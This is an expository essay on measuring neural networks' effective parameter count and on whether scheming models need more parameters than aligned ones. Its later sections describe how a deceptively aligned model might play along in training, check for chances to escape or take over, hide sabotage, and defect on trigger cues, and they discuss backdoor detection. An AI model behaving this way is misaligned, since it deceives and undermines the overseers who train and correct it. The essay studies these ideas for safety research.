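When Curth and colleagues plotted test error against the effective number of parameters measured on new inputs, the curves for all three examples returned to a U-shape. Using new inputs mattered because a regression that fits its training data perfectly predicts each training point's label exactly, so on the training inputs it always uses *n* effective parameters, however well it generalises.

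They deliberately left out deep networks, whose predictions are not obviously weighted sums of training labels. Jeffares, Curth and van der Schaar (2024), in *Deep Learning Through A Telescoping Lens*, later included some by treating each small training step as linear and adding up the steps, which turns the final prediction into an approximate weighted sum. They trained networks with one hidden layer to tell cats from dogs. As the networks grew past the size at which they fit the training data perfectly, the effective number of parameters kept rising when measured on training pictures but fell when measured on new ones.

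The method requires the gradient of the network's output for every training and test example at every training step, which probably takes too much compute for very large networks. It also needs small steps, and the version that counts parameters assumes a squared-error loss. For larger networks, researchers usually measure a property of the weights instead.

### Weight norm and curvature

The weight norm is the square root of the sum of the squared weights. It is easy to compute, and a smaller norm often goes with a simpler function, but networks with different norms can compute the same function. For example, suppose a network multiplies its input by *w*₁ and then by *w*₂, and the correct output is the input itself, so the loss is (*w*₁*w*₂ − 1)². The weights (1, 1) and (10, 0.1) compute the same function with zero loss, but their norms are about 1.4 and 10. Similarly, in a ReLU network,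 scaling up a neuron's incoming weights and bias and scaling down its outgoing weights by the same factor can change the norm without changing the function.

The norm can also grow while a network gets better at handling new data. In grokking, a network starts to do well on new data long after it has fitted its training data. One explanation was that the weights slowly shrink until the network reaches a simpler solution. Jeffares and colleagues repeated two earlier experiments. The norm shrank during grokking in one and grew in the other, so it could not have identified the change in both. In both experiments, the late improvement came as the effective number of parameters on new data diverged from the number on training data.

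Effective dimension uses the curvature of the loss instead. Maddox, Benton and Wilson (2020), in *Rethinking Parameter Counting in Deep Models*, revived this idea from work by David MacKay in the early 1990s. Around the trained weights, the loss rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. If *h*₁, *h*₂, … are the curvatures in the different directions (the eigenvalues of the matrix of second derivatives, called the Hessian), the effective dimension is

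*h*₁/(*h*₁ + *z*) + *h*₂/(*h*₂ + *z*) + …

where *z* is a constant that sets how much curvature counts as a lot. A direction much steeper than *z* adds about 1, and a much flatter one adds about 0. With *z* = 1 and curvatures of 1,000, 10, 1 and 0.001, four weights give an effective dimension of 0.999 + 0.909 + 0.5 + 0.001, or about 2.4.

Maddox and colleagues illustrated flat directions with a network of 2,181 weights that sorted points into two classes. A large change to the weights along the 500 flattest directions left every point's label the same, but a change about a hundred times smaller along the three steepest directions substantially moved the boundary between the classes. The data had determined the weights along the steep directions but not the flat ones.

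In one study, effective dimension, computed from training data alone, followed the second descent of test loss in image classifiers of increasing width. The study also reported a similar match in a linear model. Curth and colleagues object that in linear regression the measure does not fall once there are more parameters than examples, so it cannot explain double descent there.

Effective dimension still depends on how the weights are scaled. In the two-weight network, the steepest curvature is 4 at (1, 1) and about 200 at (10, 0.1), so with *z* = 1 the same function has an effective dimension of 0.8 at the first setting and 0.995 at the second. For this reason, Maddox and colleagues compare only networks with the same parameterisation. They expect the measure to predict generalisation only among networks with a low training loss.

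### The local learning coefficient

Curvature accurately describes a valley in the loss if the valley is shaped like a bowl, but the valleys of neural networks often aren't. The loss *w*⁴, for example, has zero curvature at its minimum, even though it rises on both sides. Singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed from around 2000, handles such cases by measuring volume instead. *The Local Learning Coefficient* (Lau, Furman and colleagues, 2023) adapts the theory's central quantity to individual trained networks.

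Let V(*c*) be the volume of the weight settings near a minimum whose loss is within *c* of the minimum's. As *c* shrinks towards zero,

V(*c*) ∝ *c*^λ

sometimes with an extra factor that grows like a power of log(1/*c*). The exponent λ is the local learning coefficient. If λ is large, the volume shrinks quickly, and one has to specify the weights very precisely to get a low loss. Roughly, λ is the number of extra bits needed to halve an error that is already small.

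The coefficient can be worked out exactly for three small examples:

- **Loss = *w*₁².** The loss is below *c* if *w*₁ is between −√*c* and √*c*. That interval has length 2√*c*, so λ = 1/2.
- **Loss = *w*₁² + *w*₂².** The loss is below *c* inside a circle of radius √*c*. Its area is π*c*, so λ = 1.
- **Loss = *w*₁²*w*₂².** The loss is below *c* if the product of the two weights is between −√*c* and √*c*. If each weight can range from −1 to 1, the area is 4√*c* × (1 + ½ ln(1/*c*)). The power of *c* is again 1/2, with a logarithmic factor, so λ = 1/2 although two weights are involved.

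The last example is the two-weight network again, when the right answer is always zero. If either weight is zero, the other can take any value, so the good settings form a cross instead of a point. The table gives the share of all settings between −1 and 1 that achieve a given loss:

| Loss | λ | Share with loss below 0.0001 | Share with loss below 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *w*₁² | 1/2 | 1% | 0.1% |
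| *w*₁² + *w*₂² | 1 | 0.008% | 0.00008% |
| *w*₁²*w*₂² | 1/2 | 5.6% | 0.8% |

Making the tolerance 100 times stricter cuts the middle share by a factor of 100, but it cuts the other two by a factor of only about 10 or less. At the centre of the cross, the curvature is zero in every direction, so the effective dimension there would be 0, even though the loss constrains the weights.

In ordinary statistical models, λ is half the number of parameters, so one can think of 2λ as an effective parameter count. Daniel Murfet, one of Lau's co-authors, gives an example in the AXRP podcast episode *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*. If a model has ten weights but its loss near the minimum is a sum of only eight squares, λ is 4, because two of the weights can change without affecting the loss.

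Lau and colleagues proved that λ stays the same under any smooth, reversible change in how one describes the weights. It is 1/2 at both (1, 1) and (10, 0.1), where the other two measures disagreed. But λ depends on the data, since the data determine the loss, so comparing λ for two networks trained on different tasks mixes up the complexity of the networks with the demands of the tasks.

### What a Bayesian learner would pay for complexity

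The coefficient matters for simplicity bias because of its role in Bayesian learning. A Bayesian learner starts with a prior over all weight settings and, after seeing *n* examples, gives each region of weight space a probability proportional to e^(−F), where F is the region's free energy. For large *n*, Lau and colleagues give it as approximately

F ≈ *n*L + λ ln *n*

where L is the average loss at the region's minimum. The first term penalises errors and the second penalises complexity. The second term comes from volume. After *n* examples, the settings that still matter are those whose loss is within about 1/*n* of the minimum's, and they take up a volume of about (1/*n*)^λ. The negative logarithm of that is λ ln *n*.

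Suppose two solutions fit a million examples, and the λ of one is higher by 25. Its extra complexity adds a penalty of 25 × ln 1,000,000, or about 345 nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits). If both solutions have the same loss, the odds favour the simpler one by 10¹⁵⁰ to one. The more complex solution offsets the penalty if its loss is lower by about 0.00035 per example. With only 1,000 examples, its loss would have to be lower by 0.17 per example.

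This is much like the trade-off in the two-part code, except that the penalty for complexity grows slowly with the amount of data. If the complex solution's advantage is 0.001 per example, the learner favours the simple solution up to about 317,000 examples and then switches to the complex one. In singular learning theory, such a switch is called a phase transition. As before, the learner never switches if neither solution makes errors, but here the simpler solution's lead also grows with the data.

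The formula omits smaller terms that could matter with realistic amounts of data. In the AXRP interview, Murfet says that the theory alone therefore could not establish that phase transitions would occur, even in toy systems, and that it is still unclear whether they are relevant to very large models.

### Estimating the coefficient by sampling

Nobody can measure the volume of a valley with millions of dimensions directly. Lau and colleagues instead start at the trained weights and take a random walk around them. Each step moves the weights a little way down the gradient for a small batch of examples, adds random noise, and pulls the weights back towards where they started. The estimate depends on how much the loss rises during the walk:

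λ ≈ (*n* / ln *n*) × (average loss during the walk − loss at the start)

With 50,000 examples, *n* / ln *n* is about 4,600, so an average rise in loss of 0.02 gives an estimate of about 92. If the loss is bowl-shaped, every direction adds 1/2 to the estimate, however steep it is, because the walk goes less far in steeper directions. A completely flat direction adds nothing, since the walk can go along it without raising the loss.

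The estimates were close to the true coefficients in deep linear networks with up to 100 million weights. Mathematicians have worked out the true values for these networks, which have many layers but no activation functions. No one knows the true value for a standard image classifier such as ResNet18, so Lau and colleagues recommend comparing estimates only between models that are identical except for the factor under study.

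There are several ways for an estimate to go wrong:

- If the walk is too short or the pull too strong, the weights don't explore the valley and the estimate is too low.
- If the steps are too large, the walk becomes unstable. *Using physics-inspired Singular Learning Theory to understand grokking* (2025) had to tune the settings for each experiment, and its two sets differed sixfold in step size and fivefold in the strength of the pull.
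- If training stopped before reaching a minimum, the walk may find weights with a lower loss than it started with, and the estimate can even be negative.

Known proofs that such walks eventually sample correctly often do not apply to neural networks, because the proofs are incompatible with valleys that have many flat directions, according to *From Global to Local* (2025). The paper compared several kinds of random walk on deep linear networks and found that the one adjusting its step size separately for each weight worked best. This result is encouraging, but it doesn't show how far off an estimate is in a large language model.

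### Local volume

In *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random*, Scherlis and Belrose (2025) estimate the volume of the region around the trained weights where the network behaves almost the same, rather than the rate at which that volume shrinks. They measure the volume as the probability that randomly initialised weights would land in the region. A smaller probability means that the network takes more bits to specify and is therefore more complex.

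They measure "almost the same" by KL divergence, the average number of nats lost by using one network's predicted probabilities in place of the other's. They usually set the limit at 0.01 nats. The measurement requires inputs but no correct answers, and the network doesn't have to be at a minimum of the loss. The region includes only weights reachable in a straight line from the trained network without crossing the limit.

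The estimator picks a random direction and searches for the distance *r* at which the behaviour has changed by 0.01 nats. It repeats this for perhaps a hundred or a thousand directions. In a network with N weights, the volume is a constant times the average of *r*ᴺ. (Scherlis and Belrose weight the result by the starting distribution, because some directions have no effect at all and would make the plain volume infinite. In their digit images, for instance, some pixels are never used.)

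This estimator is unbiased, meaning that its average over infinitely many runs would be correct. But nearly every run gives a volume that is far too small, often by millions of orders of magnitude. Suppose the region is an ellipsoid in 1,000 dimensions, with a radius of 1 along half of its axes and 100 along the other half. It has the same volume as a ball of radius 10. A random direction has a component along every axis, so the short axes limit the distance to the boundary, and *r* is about 1.4 in almost all directions. The estimate is then too small by a factor of (10/1.4)¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 10⁸⁵⁰, because most of the volume lies along rare directions that a sample of a thousand would almost certainly miss.

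Scherlis and Belrose sample flatter directions more often to reduce the error, then correct for the uneven sampling. For large networks, they find these directions using statistics that the training algorithm Adam already keeps for each weight. An unbiased estimate of a positive quantity has at most a 10% chance of being more than ten times the true value, so when two versions of the method disagree, the larger estimate is probably better. The improved version gives much larger volumes, but Scherlis and Belrose say it is still unclear how close these are to the true volumes.

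For Pythia 31M, a language model with 31 million weights, they estimate a probability of about 1 in 10^360,000,000, which is equivalent to about 1.2 billion bits, or 39 bits per weight. Small transformers in the capacity experiments by Morris and colleagues could store only about 3.6 bits per weight, so the Pythia figure is better read as a loose upper limit on what the model has learned.

The bias may also make the estimator rank two networks wrongly, if it misses more of the volume in one than in the other. Scherlis and Belrose therefore show the results with and without the correction. The estimate also depends on the choice of inputs. For Pythia, it uses 20 passages of text, so two networks that behave alike on those passages count as the same, even if they would differ on other text.

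Local volume also depends on the scale of the weights, unlike the local learning coefficient. If each starting weight in the two-weight network is drawn from a standard bell curve, the density at (10, 0.1) is about 2 × 10²¹ times lower than at (1, 1). Both settings give the same function, but random starting weights are far less likely to land near (10, 0.1).

The two measures also differ on flat directions. When Scherlis and Belrose varied the behavioural limit for Pythia, the volume grew with an exponent of about half the raw number of weights, as it would in an ordinary model with no spare parameters. Estimates of the local learning coefficient are lower than this. Scherlis and Belrose suspect that KL divergence or the bell-shaped starting distribution causes the difference. The volume estimator could also be a cause, because it would give the same exponent whenever all the directions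 it samples are ordinary curved ones.

### Gradient descent is not Bayesian sampling

The free-energy formula describes a Bayesian learner. Local volume predicts what training will find only if training draws weights roughly in proportion to their prior probability. Peleg and Hein's experiments are evidence that it doesn't, and Scherlis and Belrose agree that the strong version of the volume hypothesis, in which training draws weights from the Bayesian posterior, is probably false for real networks.

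They show why with a bowl-shaped loss. Suppose one direction is 100 times as steep as another. A Bayesian learner would end up with weights spread ten times as widely in the shallow direction. Gradient descent shrinks the spread exponentially, and faster in steeper directions. By the time the spread in the shallow direction has fallen by 10%, the spread in the steep direction has fallen by a factor of more than 20,000. Adding the right kind of noise would eventually produce the Bayesian spread, but would take unrealistically long. The noise in ordinary training is the wrong kind because it is stronger in steep directions.

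They reply by weakening the hypothesis. They accept that training is not Bayesian within a single valley, but the chance of ending up in one valley rather than another might still be proportional to the valleys' volumes under the starting distribution. This weaker hypothesis, which remains a conjecture, could also be consistent with Peleg and Hein's finding that gradient descent improves networks found by random guessing, provided that the improvement happens within a valley.

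Murfet also concedes in the AXRP interview that the step from Bayesian learning to gradient descent has no rigorous justification, and that researchers have to predict similar behaviour and then check for it. His group did so in transformers with about three million weights and found that training passed through four or five distinct stages, most of them barely visible in the loss. This is evidence of a similarity between the two processes in small models, though other theories also predict that networks learn in stages.

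Researchers can use the local learning coefficient and local volume to compare trained models however this dispute is resolved, because neither measure's definition depends on how the weights were found. The dispute is about whether training tends to produce the model with the lower coefficient or the larger volume. A more direct test would be to estimate the share of *starting* weights from which training arrives at a given behaviour, since this is almost exactly the probability that training produces it. Scherlis and Belrose suggest that researchers might be able to estimate this share by tracking how small changes to the starting weights alter the final ones.

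## Arguments about whether a misaligned goal needs more parameters

A bias towards low effective parameter counts would work against misaligned models only if they need more parameters than aligned ones. Most of this debate is about schemers, because they do as well in training as aligned models, so the data alone can't separate the two. Researchers disagree about whether a schemer would need fewer parameters, more parameters or about the same number. They have had no naturally occurring schemer to examine, so they reason about which parts one would contain and how many parameters each part would need.

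### Two measures of an algorithm's simplicity

Carlsmith separates two notions of simplicity that people often conflate. *Re-writing simplicity* depends on the length of the network's algorithm when re-written in a programming language such as Python. *Parameter simplicity* depends on how many parameters the network uses to encode the algorithm, with fewer being simpler. He mostly uses parameter simplicity, because it avoids an arbitrary choice of language and because parameters are a limited resource during training. He doesn't settle how to measure it, but effective parameter counts such as the local learning coefficient are natural candidates.

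Program length and parameter count can rank the simplicity of tasks differently. A Python program can repeat a step a thousand times with one extra line, while a network without loops may need separate weights for each repetition. Conversely, a network can learn to recognise faces, but nobody knows how to write a program for this that is much shorter than the list of the network's weights.

Carlsmith gives two reasons why training might favour parameter simplicity. The one he finds more convincing is that an algorithm using fewer parameters leaves more for other work, which should raise the model's reward. The other is that training may favour simple functions regardless of reward, as the experiments with random weights suggest.

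Some people use "simple" to mean "probable before seeing any data". Carlsmith calls this trivial simplicity, because it makes simple hypotheses likely by definition. Belrose and Pope raise the same problem in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*. If a description language gives short codes to likely outcomes, one has to know which goals are likely before one can say which are simple. In that case, the fact that "make paperclips" sounds simpler than "be helpful and honest" doesn't show that it is the more likely goal.

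### A schemer can have whatever goal is simplest

In his talk *How likely is deceptive alignment?*, Hubinger (2022) argues that a schemer would be simpler than an aligned model. He imagines a model with three parts: knowledge of the world, a procedure for working out how to achieve a goal, and the goal itself. He assumes that training includes enough difficult cases to eliminate any model that does not fully understand what its developers want. The remaining models all need roughly the same knowledge and planning procedure, so any difference in simplicity comes from their goals.

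He compares three kinds of model:

- **Internally aligned.** The intended goal is part of the model, which therefore needs a full description of that goal.
- **Corrigibly aligned.** The model's goal is to find out what the developers want and do it. This can be shorter, but the model has to identify the right source. Hubinger compares it to a duckling that follows the first thing it sees, a rule that fails if people raised the duckling.
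- **Deceptively aligned.** The model is a schemer. It needs only some long-term goal, and the simplest one will do.

Suppose the full description of the intended goal takes 500 bits, a reliable way to identify the developers' wishes takes 100, and a schemer's goal of "as many paperclips as possible, forever" takes 20. If developers ask for something more demanding, the first two numbers may grow, but the third will not. Hubinger therefore expects schemers to become relatively simpler as the intended goal becomes more complex.

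Someone in Hubinger's audience objected that a schemer must be more complex, because it has a goal of its own and also has to model the training process. He replied that this takes more computation but no more weights. A schemer can work out what the developers want each time it processes an input, and the result exists only in its activations, the temporary numbers a network computes along the way. The weights have to contain the knowledge and reasoning ability that make this possible, but on his assumptions an aligned model needs those too.

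How much simpler a schemer's goal is depends on how complex the intended goal is. Carlsmith points out that developers may be training for something much simpler than human values, such as collecting gold coins within an episode. He also notes that Hubinger and others have elsewhere described predicting the next token as about as simple as the simplest long-term goals. If the intended goal is that simple, a schemer would save few or no parameters.

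Carlsmith also doubts one of the argument's predictions. If training strongly favours simple goals regardless of the path it takes, a model trained to collect gold coins could end up with the goal of maximising the amount of hydrogen in the universe, merely because that goal happened to be the simplest. In most stories about schemers, the goal is instead related to training, such as getting gold things over all time. This might be because concepts used often in training are easier to turn into goals, but the intended goal and the reward would then gain the same advantage, since they are used often too.

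### Deception takes extra work

A schemer has to do some reasoning that an aligned model can skip. Carlsmith lists three kinds:

1. It has to work out that performing well in training will serve its long-term goal.
2. It has to keep checking whether it could now escape or take over, even though people may set traps that look like opportunities.
3. If it sabotages its developers' work in the meantime, it also has to plan the sabotage and hide it.

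The third is optional, and without it a schemer can behave just like a model that wants reward until it has a very clear opportunity. The second is harder the more closely people watch the model. Carlsmith compares it to planning a coup in a state where the police monitor everyone, control much of the news and constantly try to trick people into revealing disloyalty. A model that spends too much effort on checking will do its assigned task less well, and training will penalise it.

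Researchers usually call these "speed costs" because they take computation. Carlsmith thinks they could take parameters too. If a model's goals and abilities aren't cleanly separated, reasoning about when to defect may need its own parameters. A schemer could avoid repeating the reasoning by storing its conclusion, "do well in training", but that would also take parameters. Training might then keep the conclusion, which produces the good behaviour, and discard the long-term goal that led to it.

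He roughly estimates how much computation a schemer would lose. His example is a network with 1,000 layers that carries out at most 10,000 steps in sequence for each input. If a schemer needs 10 of those steps to decide to play along, and can't start on its task until it has decided, it loses about 0.1% of its computation. He estimates, as explained below, that a simpler goal would save at most 0.0001% of the model's parameters. Because the first percentage is a thousand times the second, he concludes that the extra reasoning probably outweighs the benefit of a simpler goal.

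Carlsmith acknowledges that this comparison is fragile. A given share of computation may not matter as much to training as the same share of parameters. The estimate also assumes that the model decides afresh for every input. A model writing a 1,000-token answer could decide once, at the start, and refer back to that decision. The 10 steps would then be 0.0001% of 10 million, and the thousandfold difference would disappear.

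Some misaligned models avoid the extra reasoning. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* describes wanting reward as a simple goal that needs no instrumental reasoning about how good behaviour now serves some further end. A model with this goal behaves well when people reward good behaviour and badly when they mistakenly reward bad behaviour. Even if a penalty on slower computation rules out schemers, it need not rule out reward-seekers.

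Hubinger agrees that schemers are slower, but he doubts that a preference for speed will protect us. He cites double descent, using a graph of language models trained to translate, in which the smallest models that can fit the training data have the worst test loss. He treats choosing the smallest such model as a preference for speed, because a smaller network does less computation. He concludes that developers will move away from this preference to get better models.

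Hubinger's graph doesn't separate the effect of limiting computation from the effect of limiting storage, because shrinking a network reduces both. It also varies the raw number of parameters, while parameter simplicity concerns how many the solution uses. In the examples that Curth and colleagues re-examined, the effective number of parameters fell beyond the peak as the raw number rose. So the graph is a reason not to make networks as small as possible, but it doesn't show that training is unaffected by how much reasoning or how many effective parameters an algorithm needs.

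Byrnes accepts in the comments on *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* that deception takes more computation than honesty, because a deceptive model has to keep track of both the truth and its cover story. This counts somewhat against scheming if networks are biased towards fast algorithms, but he thinks the effect might be infinitesimal. The extra computation would make no difference in Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction that weights programs by their length, regardless of how long they take to run.

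### Shallow networks and gradual functions

Belrose and Pope briefly argue that networks are biased against the kind of algorithm scheming requires, regardless of its length.

The first argument is that modern deep networks behave like collections of shallower ones. Residual connections let a signal bypass a layer, so there are eight routes through three layers, and only one uses all three. Belrose and Pope say that scheming seems to require a chain of if-then steps ("if I am in training, and if good behaviour will let me keep my goal, then..."), which would be hard to carry out in a shallow network.

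*infinite width mlps as an ensemble prior* studies an extreme version of this idea, a network with infinitely many random features that learns only how much weight to give each one. The network adds together many simple features, none of which has to be good alone. The maximum complexity of a contributing feature grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data, reaching about 40 bits with a trillion examples. A 50-bit feature would need about a thousand times more data.

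But the same analysis predicts that such a network would generalise poorly on interesting tasks. Real networks can learn new features and build later ones from earlier ones, so the 40-bit limit need not apply to them. A language model can also write out its reasoning and read it back, which gives it many more steps than it has layers. A network that couldn't manage a short chain of if-then steps also couldn't do much of the planning that developers want.

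The other claim concerns low-frequency functions, whose output changes little when their input changes slightly. *Neural Redshift* found that ReLU and GELU networks with random weights nearly always compute such functions. Belrose and Pope infer that networks are biased against scheming, because a schemer has to change its behaviour dramatically in response to subtle signs that it is no longer in a test. AISafety.info's *what are inductive biases* gives this as an example of a safety argument we could make if we knew the inductive biases of AI models.

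A reader replied that nobody knows how to tell whether a high-level behaviour is low-frequency, and that claims that pursuing a goal has a short description length are about as vague. The same behaviour can also look gradual or abrupt depending on what counts as the input. "This is a test" and "this is real" might differ by only a few words in the text a model reads, but by a large amount in its internal representation of the situation. If so, the model could switch between two behaviours with a single cut-off, as with the simple feature in the experiments by Shah, Tamuly and colleagues.

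Networks can learn sharp changes of behaviour. In the insecure-code study by Betley and colleagues, one model gave malicious answers only when a trigger phrase appeared, but its training data contained examples with and without the trigger. Ordinary training would not include rewarded examples of a schemer defecting, so a bias towards gradual functions could still make defection less likely to arise by itself.

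### Pointing at a concept the model already has

Carlsmith thinks the difference in the complexity of the goals is very small. He first estimates how many parameters it takes to represent a concept such as honesty. Suppose a model has a trillion parameters, uses at most 1% of its capacity for concepts of this kind, and knows at least 10,000 of them. That gives

1% × 1,000,000,000,000 / 10,000 = 1,000,000

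parameters per concept at most. If the simplest long-term goal took just one parameter, a schemer would save 999,999 by leaving honesty out of its goal, or about a millionth of the model.

Even this is probably an overestimate, because a schemer also needs the concept of honesty. It has to know what its developers want in order to pretend to want it. An aligned model and a schemer would therefore both represent honesty, reward and paperclips, and would differ only in which concept guides their behaviour. The relevant quantity is the number of extra parameters a model needs to turn a concept it already has into a goal.

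Hubinger sometimes describes this as a pointer, an instruction such as "pursue *that*", where "that" refers to a concept stored elsewhere in the model. Carlsmith asks why it should take more parameters to point at a complex concept than at a simple one. He compares "pleasure" with "wabi-sabi", a Japanese ideal of imperfect and impermanent beauty. Wabi-sabi may be harder to learn, but someone who understands both may find them equally easy to pursue.

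Pointers to different goals could differ in length if the model kept its concepts in something like a numbered list. Carlsmith imagines pleasure at position 15, which takes about 4 bits to write down, and wabi-sabi at position 125,355, which takes about 17. If the intended goal were at position 12,634, its pointer would take about 14 bits, while a suitable goal for a schemer somewhere in the first hundred would need at most 7. He thinks this is probably the best version of the simplicity argument, though he doubts that models contain such lists.

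He then puts a limit on how many parameters a schemer could save this way. Suppose a model has 2⁵⁰ concepts, or about 10¹⁵. Fifty bits are enough to give each one a different code, so an efficient code needs no more than 50 bits on average. If the intended goal has a pointer of average length and each bit takes one parameter, the simplest possible schemer saves at most 50 parameters, or one twenty-billionth of a trillion-parameter model.

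### Whether 50 bits is a lot

Saving even a small share of a model's capacity can make a solution much more likely. If the prior probability of a solution halves with each additional bit, a schemer that needs 50 fewer bits than an aligned model is 2⁵⁰, or about 10¹⁵, times as likely a priori. This factor doesn't depend on the size of the model.

Hubinger thinks training favours schemers by some unknown number of bits, which developers have to offset by influencing training in other ways. If the number is 10, the odds favour schemers by about 1,000 to one, and he suggests that a fairly modest technique might be enough. If it is 10,000, developers may need to change how training works altogether. Carlsmith's 50 bits would be much nearer the lower figure.

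If a prior halves a model's probability with each extra bit, it penalises the bits used for extra machinery as much as those used for the goal. Suppose a schemer needs 50 fewer bits than an aligned model to specify its goal, but 60 more bits in its weights to decide when to comply and when to defect. It is then 10 bits longer overall and about 1,000 times less likely. Small differences in length therefore change the odds a lot, but the prior alone doesn't determine whether they favour the schemer.

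A Bayesian learner weighs parameters by how tightly the data constrain them. Fifty fully constrained weights add 25 to the local learning coefficient, the same difference as in the earlier comparison of two solutions that fit a million examples. In that comparison, an extra loss of 0.00035 nats per example cancelled the simpler solution's advantage. A scheming model would lose the whole advantage of its simpler goal if the effort of scheming made its predictions that much worse.

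The result is quite different if training favours simplicity only because unused parameters can do other work. At the 3.6 bits per weight that Morris and colleagues measured, 50 spare parameters could store 180 more bits in a model that can already store 3.6 trillion. It is hard to see how such a small gain could affect training. Carlsmith thinks the saving in parameters and the extra computation could both easily be too small to matter, since choices such as when to stop training might have a larger effect.

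Carlsmith's conclusion that 50 parameters are negligible is reasonable if training rewards spare capacity, but not if it samples solutions according to their length in bits. The experiments on random weights and small networks give some support to sampling by length, while Peleg and Hein's results show that gradient descent itself also favours some solutions over others. Nobody has tested whether either finding applies to the pointer to a goal inside a large pretrained model. Carlsmith adds that one common explanation of simplicity bias, that it suits a world full of simple patterns, applies less well to goals, because there is no true goal for a simple guess to match. A bias built into the network could still affect its goals, just as a person used to simple scientific theories might come to prefer a simple morality.

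Description length may also be the wrong measure. According to *Simple versus Short*, the complexity that matters in singular learning theory is related to the number of parameters used but differs from the length of the shortest description. In one setting, this complexity includes a bias towards algorithms that correct their own errors as they run, so two algorithms of equal length could differ in probability. It is unclear whether this would favour a schemer.

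Schemers could also be more probable as a group without any of them being simpler than the aligned model, as in the counting argument. If each of the 2⁵⁰ concepts had a 50-bit pointer and half of them could motivate scheming, each schemer's description would be as long as the aligned model's, but there would be 2⁴⁹ schemers. So even if a schemer and an aligned model had equal effective parameter counts, training could still be more likely to produce a schemer.

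### The cost of a rare exception

Another way to think about whether scheming needs more parameters is to treat it as an exception added to a well-behaved model. *Backdoors as an analogy for deceptive alignment*, from the non-profit Alignment Research Center, compares a schemer to a model with a backdoor, which behaves normally until it receives a secret trigger. The comparison is purely theoretical, and the researchers tested no trained models.

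One analysis of backdoors uses a game between an attacker and a defender. The attacker picks an original function, a trigger is drawn at random, and the attacker then picks a backdoored function from the same class. The two functions must disagree on the trigger but may disagree on only a small share ε of ordinary inputs. The defender receives either the original function with an ordinary input or the backdoored function with the trigger, and has to tell which. The trigger is random because the defender could do no better than guess if the attacker chose it freely.

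With unlimited computing power, the defender can win reliably if and only if ε is small compared with

1 / (capacity of the class)

where capacity has its meaning from classical learning theory. For neural networks, ARC takes it to be similar to the number of parameters.

The defender wins by training new models on the suspect model's answers to ordinary inputs, then taking a vote among them. Suppose the capacity is a million and each new model is trained on 10 million examples. If the backdoor affects one ordinary input in a billion, each new model has about a 1% chance of being trained on an affected input. Most of the new models will therefore learn the original function and disagree with the suspect model on the trigger. If the backdoor affects one input in a million, each new model is trained on about 10 affected inputs and may learn the backdoor too.

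ARC assumes that developers use more training data for larger models, in proportion to the number of parameters. In a network with N parameters, an exception that affects many more than one input in N would then come up repeatedly in training, and training would remove it. To survive in a network with a trillion parameters, an exception must affect fewer than about one input in a trillion. If the trigger is an arbitrary pattern, picking out something so rare takes at least 40 bits, compared with 20 bits for a network with a million parameters. The number of bits doubles while the number of parameters grows a millionfold, which suggests that an exception takes up a smaller share of a larger network.

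But a schemer could use things it knows anyway to answer a question such as "could I get away with this now?" and treat the answer as its trigger. The trigger would then not be an arbitrary pattern, and the 40 bits might be unnecessary. ARC's researchers themselves doubt that the defender's method would carry over to schemers. Training a new model from scratch could produce another schemer for the same reasons as before, and methods that favour "normal" functions may favour scheming if planning towards a goal is a very general strategy.

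Even a real difference might be impossible to find in practice. ARC's paper also proves that, under certain cryptographic assumptions, an attacker can hide a backdoor that changes the output for just one input, and no defender with realistic computing power can detect it appreciably better than by guessing. Ordinary training is unlikely to produce anything so precise, though trained networks are already hard to understand. Developers can also observe all of training, which might reveal what is hidden in the final weights.

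### Predictions for four kinds of misalignment

Schemers are only one kind of misaligned model, and arguments about them don't apply to the others. The table compares four kinds with an aligned model that has the same architecture and does equally well in training.

| Kind of misaligned model | Predicted effective parameter count | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Follows the intended rule, with memorised exceptions | Higher | Each exception needs storage |
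| Follows a wrong but simple proxy | Lower | The proxy omits distinctions that the intended rule makes |
| Schemes | Slightly lower, slightly higher or the same | Savings on the goal compete with the cost of extra reasoning |
| Has a bad persona learned in pretraining | About the same | The good and bad personas both exist already |

The difference grows with the number of memorised exceptions. Picking out 1,000 examples among a trillion takes about 31,000 bits, which would use about 8,700 weights at 3.6 bits per weight. A preference for simplicity works against models that memorise exceptions, just as it works against lookup tables.

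The opposite holds for a simple proxy, such as the colour of the ground or going right in CoinRun. *Spectral Bias in Practice* (2021) cites Shah and colleagues and Madry and colleagues, who argue that a robust model has to be more complex than a non-robust one. It also cites others who argue that smoother functions, which are simpler in that sense, are more robust. Both can be right, because one function can be too simple to use the shape of a cow and another can be so irregular that tiny changes to a picture alter its answer. The prediction also applies only when the proxy is simpler, which the pattern rule in the experiment with coloured digits was not. In a model that already represents both the proxy and the intended goal, the difference may shrink to the few bits needed to point to one of them.

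Bad personas should be the hardest to detect by counting parameters, because fine-tuning mainly changes which existing character the model imitates. A persona that is malicious only when coding might need slightly more parameters than one that is always malicious. A rank-1 adapter was enough to produce emergent misalignment, but making a model kind might take an equally small change.

For schemers, the result could also depend on the inputs used for the measurement. A schemer's goal makes no difference to its performance in training, as Hubinger also notes, so the weights that encode the goal could vary without changing the training loss. The local learning coefficient would then leave those weights out of the model's complexity. But changing the goal would change the model's behaviour on inputs where it detected a chance to defect, so local volume measured on those inputs would include the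 weights.

Either way, current methods would probably miss a difference of 50 bits. Scherlis and Belrose's estimate for Pythia 31M was about 1.2 billion bits, so detecting a 50-bit difference would require accuracy to about one part in 24 million.

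## Measured complexity of networks that generalise badly

Other kinds of bad generalisation should change a network's complexity by far more than the 50 bits a schemer's goal might save, and researchers have measured the complexity of networks that show several of these kinds. The results fit the predictions for memorised exceptions and simple proxies fairly well, but none of these measurements compares a good goal with a bad one on equal terms.

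### Networks trained to fail on held-out images

Scherlis and Belrose used their volume estimator to compare two versions of an image classifier with 3.4 million weights. They trained one normally on CIFAR-10. Following Huang and colleagues, they trained the other with an extra loss term that encouraged bad performance on a separate "poison" set of images. This poisoned network still fitted its ordinary training images well but did worse than the normal one on new images.

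Scherlis and Belrose correctly predicted that the network that generalised worse would have the smaller local volume. The result held with and without their correction for flat directions. They measured the volumes on 1,024 held-out images that were not in the poison set, so the estimator detected the extra complexity without using the images that had caused it. They got the same result on the ordinary training images, where the two networks' behaviour was indistinguishable. They hope such measurements can eventually help detect backdoors or scheming.

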